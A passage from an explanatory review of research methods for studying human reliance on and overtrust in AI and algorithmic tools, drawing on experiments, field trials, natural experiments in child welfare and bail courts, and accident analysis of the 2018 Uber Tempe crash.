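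The design effect does not weaken comparisons within an organisation. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a planned study in which 350 clinicians from six hospitals will judge treatment plans for nine patients. The study will randomise whether each clinician sees, for each patient, a plan from an AI or one taken from the care the patient actually received. Six hospitals are enough for that comparison, but too few to show which kinds of hospital make clinicians more willing to accept the AI's plans.

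### A chatbot experiment in six countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used a randomised design across several cultures in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. About 68% found it at least somewhat humanlike. The average rating was higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

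People in countries more culturally distant from the United States tended to find the chatbot more humanlike (*r* = 0.52), but the correlation is based on ten countries and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.127). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, so the data are consistent with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one.

The researchers then randomised the chatbot's design for 2,400 other people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The chatbot either had a human name and icon, wrote informally and replied at varying speeds, or had a robot icon and gave quick, neutral replies. Independently of this, the researchers made it either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task. Everyone knew that they were talking to an AI.

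Afterwards, participants played a trust game for real rewards, in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. They had rated the most humanlike chatbot 0.39 points higher for human likeness on a five-point scale than the least humanlike one, and had sent it more messages (*d* = 0.25). But they entrusted almost the same number of points to both (*d* = 0.002), and further tests ruled out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Making the chatbot more humanlike had not made it seem more competent or intelligent, which may explain why people did not trust it more.

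The average could hide opposite effects in different countries. Humanlike design raised stated trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with a humanlike style but little warmth lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effect of human likeness depends on culture, which would be a cross-level interaction between design and country.

Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence about the average. They compared three versions of the chatbot with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of these would probably be statistically significant even if the design had no effect anywhere. Each version had only about 100 people per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. Also, a significant effect in one country and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the two effects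 differ. Researchers have to test that difference directly, for example with the product *DZ*.

The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a significant effect on perceived human likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract states that humanlike design reliably increased it in all the countries. The drop in trust in Japan may therefore have had little to do with the chatbot seeming more human. All four researchers did the work at Google, which has a commercial interest in how people respond to chatbots.

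The experiment also provides little evidence about overtrust. The chatbot did not give people wrong answers to accept or reject, and nobody established how much trust it deserved. A design that left people's trust unchanged could therefore have left them trusting the chatbot too much.

### A study of all three levels

A more direct test would vary both the interface and the institution and measure whether people accept wrong outputs. It might involve 1,000 clinicians in 40 hospitals. Some weeks beforehand, the researchers would measure the clinicians' attitudes to AI and test how well they diagnose patients without it.

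The study would then randomly assign 20 hospitals to an accountability rule requiring clinicians to explain a random sample of their decisions, whether or not they followed the AI. The other 20 would have no such rule. Each clinician would diagnose 60 past patients, 20 without AI, 20 with an AI output alone and 20 with an AI output and the evidence for it. Different clinicians would see the same patient in different conditions, so that hard cases would not all fall in one condition. The order of the conditions would also vary, because clinicians who have learnt to look for evidence may keep doing so when it is no longer shown.

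The AI would be wrong in some cases and right in the rest, and the researchers would record responses to incorrect and correct advice separately, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). If the rule only made clinicians more suspicious, they would reject more advice of both kinds. If it made them check more carefully, they should reject more incorrect advice without also rejecting more correct advice. The cases without AI would show how many of the same mistakes clinicians make unaided.

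The checking condition suggests that all three products in the model will be negative for wrong outputs. Evidence makes errors easier to find, expertise helps people interpret that evidence, and accountability gives them a reason to look. People with favourable attitudes to AI should accept more wrong outputs, as they did in Beck and colleagues' study, but also reject fewer right ones. If the products are close to zero instead, hospitals could improve their displays, training and rules without worrying much about how they fit together.

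Forty hospitals would give a reasonable estimate of the rule's average effect, but might be too few to show that the effect depends on expertise or the display. The researchers should publish the range of interaction sizes that fit their data, since a nonsignificant result could still be compatible with a large interaction.

### Planted errors

Researchers cannot ethically give doctors deliberately wrong advice about current patients, but they can use past cases, where a mistake harms nobody. Telling participants which outputs are wrong would ruin the experiment, so it is hard to avoid deceiving them or withholding some information. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), researchers invited doctors to evaluate a decision-support tool without telling them that some of its answers and citations were wrong.

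A reasonable compromise is to tell participants that the AI can make mistakes, as many real products tell their users, and to go through the planted errors with them afterwards. Without that review, a doctor might remember a planted error as medical fact. The hospitals should receive only group results, because staff might fear for their jobs if a manager could see how many errors each person missed. Staff must also be free to refuse, even if their hospital has agreed to take part.

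Most experiments plant far more errors than a working system would make. Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues contained errors, as did 12 of the 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment. Sánchez cautions that the mammography figures do not apply directly to practice.

Researchers raise the error rate in experiments because studying rare errors takes many cases. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, a clinician has to judge 800 cases to encounter eight errors. At an error rate of 20%, 40 cases are enough. But people who notice many errors may become more careful, in which case the experiment will underestimate how often they miss a rare one. The effect of a display or a rule could also change with the error rate. An accountability rule might make people search carefully when one output in five is wrong, but not when they have seen hundreds of correct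 ones.

One remedy is to assign participants to different error rates at random. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compares people who see different numbers of errors, to test the hypothesis that those who see more will use the AI less. In the hospital study, half of the clinicians might see errors in 20% of the AI's outputs and the other half in 5%. If the lower rate made them miss a larger share of errors, that would suggest that people might miss an even larger share at 1%. The study would not show how much larger, and a few hours of cases cannot reproduce the complacency that may develop over years.

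Even if researchers varied the error rate, they could not randomly assign expertise. They could randomly assign some clinicians to a training course and see whether it changes how they use the evidence, but a short course cannot provide years of experience. If experts benefited more from the display, the reason might be their age, seniority or confidence rather than their expertise.

The accountability rule would also be weaker than a real one. Clinicians would know that they were judging past patients, and explaining a decision to a researcher is much less frightening than facing a lawsuit. Hospitals that volunteer may already take safety more seriously than others. Researchers also cannot randomly assign a country's liability law or decades of public faith in computers, so the study would test only the institutional factors that a hospital can change.

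## Field data, accident analysis and other ways to study whole systems

Researchers can study changes they could not impose themselves, such as a state rewriting its bail rules or a software fault giving officials wrong advice about real families. If the change affects some cases but not other, similar ones, researchers can compare the two groups, which they call a natural experiment. They can also follow people's use of a system for years, or work backwards from an accident.

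### When a fault gave caseworkers the wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

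A fault then made some scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's record, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. If they had blindly followed the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of both groups. More than half of the investigated families in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second. Staff also investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake.

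The fault allows a causal comparison because nobody chose which families would get a wrong score. But it affected families whose records contained something for the queries to miss, so it was not random, and callers may also have reported more alarming things about these families. The comparison therefore shows that staff used other information, but not that they noticed an error. For example, a staff member who hears that a small child has been alone for two days will investigate whatever the score is.

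To isolate the score's influence, researchers can instead compare calls that deserved the same score but were shown with different ones. Among calls that deserved a flag, staff investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. Yet introducing the tool had raised the share of such calls they investigated from 58% to 71%. If the tool influenced staff that much, they should have investigated fewer of the calls with wrongly low scores. Perhaps those calls were more worrying in other ways.

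Staff were also better at correcting some errors than others. Outside the highest band of scores, they investigated calls whose scores were too high about as often as calls with correct scores.

Even so, the result is much more encouraging than most laboratory findings on wrong advice. One reason may be that the staff had far more information than a typical participant. They heard the call and could open the full records, which still contained the correct data. They had also learnt to read those records before the tool existed. In the checking condition, *d* was high and *c* fairly low. The errors were also mostly small, whereas experimenters usually plant errors large enough to change the right answer.

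De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary any of these conditions, so they cannot say which ones mattered. They ask whether staff who joined after the tool was introduced and never learnt to work without it would do as well.

### Good and bad departures from advice

Ignoring a system's advice helps only if people ignore it in the right cases. This is difficult to measure in court, because if a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

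In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a way to estimate the accuracy of bail decisions despite these missing outcomes. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict misconduct before trial.

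These findings are compatible with the Allegheny study. Most of the judges' overrides concerned ordinary recommendations, whereas the caseworkers' most impressive corrections were to scores distorted by a fault. Someone who is good at overruling a broken tool could still be bad at overruling one that works. In both studies, though, good overrides seem to depend on having information that the system lacks.

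Officials also care about things other than accuracy. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which examines judges' resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending, mentions that Virginia's risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Many judges did not, perhaps because they see youth as a reason for mercy even when it predicts reoffending. Researchers who count every departure from the tool as a mistake assume that prediction is all that matters. But discretion can also do harm. In Kentucky, judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

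Kentucky also provides a natural experiment on why judges follow advice. Before June 2011, bail judges there saw each defendant's risk score but no recommendation. They then began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants with scores below a cut-off. Defendants just below the cut-off are much like those just above it, so any new difference in how judges treated the two groups after June 2011 probably results from the recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

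Judges already had the scores, so better information is unlikely to explain this. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. In that case, blame would have changed judges' reliance without changing their trust. Judges may also have read the recommendations as a sign of what the state wanted them to do, and court records alone cannot separate the two explanations.

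### Trials in real courts and clinics

In a field trial, researchers randomly assign the use of a system during ordinary work. This gives stronger causal evidence than a natural experiment, but researchers still have to choose a good measure of reliance. *Man and machine* reports that judges in a trial of a risk tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time when they received them, but they would have made some of those decisions without the tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) addresses this by comparing judges alone, judges with a risk tool and the tool alone. The tool tended to be harsher than the judges, whether or not they had seen its recommendations.

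*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialist doctors at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients first described their symptoms to a chatbot, with or without help from staff. The chatbot then wrote a report for the doctor that included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, doctors saw a report with only age and sex.

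Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. The time saved could mean that doctors had fewer questions left to ask, or that they accepted the chatbot's conclusions without much thought. To investigate, Tao and colleagues used notes from 876 consultations to train a classifier to tell which patients had used the chatbot. It did about as well as random guessing (F1 score 0.57). The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers call the classifier's failure compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

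That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had the doctors read the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, but a doctor could still adopt a diagnosis and write it up in their own words. Most of the doctors (72) found the chatbot useful for decisions, and 63 of them named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably influenced at least some of them.

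The classifier could also miss harmful reliance because it looks for differences across whole sets of notes. Suppose the chatbot's main diagnosis is wrong for one patient in 20, and doctors adopt half of these wrong diagnoses. Then 2.5% of patients would be given a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot, but that is probably too few changed notes for a classifier to detect.

In a separate comparison, the doctor's diagnosis agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. So when doctors recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's at least 92% of the time. This could mean that the chatbot was usually right or that doctors usually followed it.

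The researchers could have separated these explanations by having the control patients use the chatbot too, but not showing its reports to their doctors. If doctors agreed with 80% of the chatbot's diagnoses when they had not seen its reports and 92% when they had, seeing the reports would account for the difference of 12 percentage points. Independent experts could then judge whether the extra agreement was with correct or incorrect diagnoses.

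### Following trust over time

The chatbot trial recruited patients for less than three months, which is too short to show how doctors' habits change over years. Usage logs can cover much longer periods, and they record how often people accept an output, change it, open its source or switch the system off.

A user's acceptance rate may rise because the system has improved. Suppose she accepts 95% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, she accepts 84% of its outputs. If an update makes it right 95% of the time, she accepts 92%, although she is exactly as careful as before. If she then became careless and accepted 80% of wrong outputs, she would miss twice as many errors, but her logged acceptance rate would rise by only two percentage points, to 94%.

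The same ambiguity affects the figures on automatic approval by experienced users of Claude Code. For Allegheny County, researchers also had some evidence about the quality of decisions. After the county introduced the tool, staff's decisions followed its scores more closely, and the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Greater reliance therefore coincided with better-targeted investigations, though other changes over the same period could have contributed.

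Reliance can also fall over time. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges in Virginia at first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool but later relied on it less. A study of only the early period would have exaggerated the tool's lasting influence.

Researchers can track the system's accuracy over time by having experts check a random sample of outputs every month, including ones that users accepted. If a company releases an update to some users before others, researchers can also compare similarly experienced users of different versions.

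Logs do not record what people think or the checks they make elsewhere, such as phoning a colleague. Repeated surveys can fill part of this gap. Researchers can ask people how many of the system's last 100 outputs they think were wrong, then compare the answer with the audited figure. Someone who answers "one" when the true figure is six overestimates the system's reliability, whether or not their trust has changed since the last survey.

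The surveys should follow the same people, including those who stop using the system. Suppose 50 users rate their trust at 4 out of 7 and 50 rate it at 6, for an average of 5. If half of the first group stop using the system, the average among the remaining users rises to 5.3 without anyone trusting it more.

### Working backwards from an accident

Some failures are too rare for any survey or trial to catch, but investigators can learn from them afterwards if they look beyond the last person who could have prevented them. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or software, acts on a process according to its "process model", which is its picture of the process's current state. Feedback keeps that picture up to date. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because a controller's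 process model is wrong or because nobody is responsible for controlling a particular danger. In these terms, an overtrusting operator's process model includes abilities the machine lacks.

Leveson's method for analysing accidents is called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). UL's *Introduction to STAMP, STPA and CAST* lists its steps as gathering the facts, mapping who controlled what, looking for flaws in that control, and working out how to fix them. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how CAST works. A test car with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

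According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, it lost the record of her earlier movement and so could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash.

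In the control structure, the software drove the car, the operator supervised the software, and Uber's managers supervised the operators and engineers. Arizona and the federal government could set conditions for testing. Each level needed feedback from the one below. For example, the operator needed to know when the software's detections were uncertain, and the managers needed to know whether operators were watching the road.

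To find the flaws in control, the analyst asks what each controller was supposed to do, what information it had and why its actions made sense at the time. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Managers had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and a few months before the crash they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Arizona had no process for approving tests on safety grounds. The engineers were relying on the operator to brake, and managers assumed she would be watching.

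After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and let Volvo's own emergency braking work while the software was driving. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review companies' plans for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed the failings of Uber and Arizona as contributing factors. Leveson's approach focuses mostly on systemic causes, because they can contribute to many different accidents, and does not rank a probable cause above contributing factors. In this case, a replacement operator would still have been alone in the same car with the same software.

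### Macrae's five sources of risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 official, company and press reports on the crash and sorted its causes into five groups.

| Source of risk | What it covers | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on one another | A wrong label left the software with no predicted path, so it did not brake early |
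| Organisational | Supervision, expertise, human factors and regulation | Uber had no safety management system and cut the operators from two to one |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Managers reportedly prized miles driven, and Uber assumed that operators would stay vigilant |
| Epistemic | What people know and fail to learn | Operators often met people crossing mid-road, but the software still handled them badly |
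| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | Volvo's emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove |

The scheme helps trace how one cause acts through another. Press reports linked Uber's push to accumulate miles to its decision to use a single operator, which left nobody else in the car to notice that she was looking at her phone. Macrae also connects Uber's wish for a smoother ride with the one-second delay before emergency action.

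Much of the evidence on culture comes from press interviews with Uber staff. Macrae calls the scheme provisional because it rests on one case. Some of the groups overlap, since reliance on human vigilance is listed as a structural risk and the belief that such vigilance works is listed as a cultural one. No group covers the operator's own attitudes and experience, so a researcher studying individual operators would need to add one.

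The crash is also a less clear case of overtrust than it first appears. The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but she may have been bored rather than convinced that the software could handle everything. According to a press report cited by Macrae, Uber's cars had recently needed human intervention every one to three miles. If that was true of her route, a long run of faultless driving cannot explain why she stopped watching. However, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes that evening, on a circuit that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

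### Hindsight and uneventful journeys

Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to get clear of the car, which takes about half a second. If she had, the trip would have been uneventful and nobody would have investigated it, even though the operator, software and managers were the same. Knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Analysts using CAST try to counter this by asking why each decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it, but they still know the outcome.

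More fundamentally, accident reports have no comparison group, a problem that also limits NHTSA's analysis of Tesla crashes. The operator looked away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, but operators on trips that ended safely may have looked away just as much.

Researchers can build a comparison group from ordinary records. Suppose they collect camera footage from 100 near misses and 100 uneventful journeys on the same roads at the same times of day. If operators looked away for long periods in 80 of the near misses but only 20 of the uneventful journeys, the odds of a long look away are 16 times as high in the near misses. Uber already had cameras in its cars, so a study like this would have been possible before its fatal crash.

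The same problem affects organisational causes. Other companies may have used a single operator and pressured staff without killing anyone. An accident analysis can show how several causes combined in one case and suggest causes that no experimenter had thought to test, but it cannot show how often the same combination does no harm.

### Observing work and simulating it

In an ethnography, researchers spend weeks or months watching people work and talking to them. This can reveal behavior that records miss. A log might show that a benefits officer marked 120 cases as reviewed, while an observer sees her tick the boxes at the end of the day without opening the files. Court records have similar gaps. *Ghosting the Machine* notes that Virginia's judges differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and in how much they knew about it. A sentence that departs from a recommendation might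 come from a judge who considered the score and rejected it, or from one who never looked at it.

Ethnographers can also discover unwritten rules, such as a manager's habit of praising only the fastest staff. But people may work more carefully while someone is watching, and the few offices studied may not resemble the rest. Comparing an office where errors are common with a similar one where they are rare would help identify which habits matter, though the two could still differ in other ways.

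Simulation lets researchers study combinations of events that would be too slow or dangerous to create in real life. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a month, five of them wrong, and a check finds 80% of errors. Staff who check 60% of the outputs find an average of 2.4 errors a month. If they check only 5%, they find about one every five months, and the system seems to have become 12 times more reliable. If staff check less whenever they find fewer errors, checking could almost stop. A modeller can then test whether planting two known errors a month would prevent this.

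Such results depend on the assumptions behind them. If professional pride leads real staff to keep checking, the decline may never happen. Simulations also test only what their designers include. Macrae reports that Uber gave simulation a low priority. Simulating thousands of pedestrians crossing mid-road might well have exposed the software's weakness, but it would not have shown that an operator might watch television.

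### Choosing and combining designs

No design is best for every question, and the ones that reach the institutional level tend to give weaker causal evidence.

| Design | Levels it covers | Causal strength | Realism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial experiment | Technical, some institutional; individual traits measured | Strong for whatever researchers randomise | Low to medium | Short use and mild consequences |
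| Cluster-randomised trial | All three | Strong for the rule or tool assigned | High | Needs many organisations |
| Field trial within an organisation | Mainly technical and individual | Strong | High | May measure reliance poorly |
| Natural experiment | Depends on what changed | Medium to strong | Very high | Affected cases may differ from the rest |
| Usage logs and repeated surveys | Technical and individual; institutional if rules change | Weak to medium | Very high | The system and its users change together |
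| Accident analysis | All three | Weak | Very high | Hindsight and no uneventful cases |
| Ethnography | Individual and institutional | Weak | Very high | Few sites, and observers may affect behaviour |
| Simulation | Any that the modeller includes | Strong only within the model | Low | Results depend on assumptions |

Researchers can combine study designs to make up for the weaknesses of each. Analysis of the Tempe crash, for example, suggests that removing a second operator might make the remaining one less attentive, but one crash is not enough to establish this.

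Suppose a company switches to single operators at some test sites before others. Before the change, camera footage shows long glances away from the road on 10% of journeys at every site. Afterwards, the figure rises to 18% at the sites that switched and 12% at those that did not. Software improvements at every site could account for the two-point rise at the sites that did not switch. If the sites that switched would otherwise have followed the same trend, the switch accounts for the other six points of their eight-point rise.

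However, the company may have switched its quietest sites first, and operators may get bored sooner on quiet roads. Researchers could check this in a driving simulator by randomly assigning people to work alone or in pairs and then having a virtual pedestrian step into the road. If people working alone also miss the pedestrian more often there, the choice of sites is unlikely to explain the whole result. If they do not, the effect may take weeks of real driving to appear, and researchers could ride along with operators to see what changes over that time.
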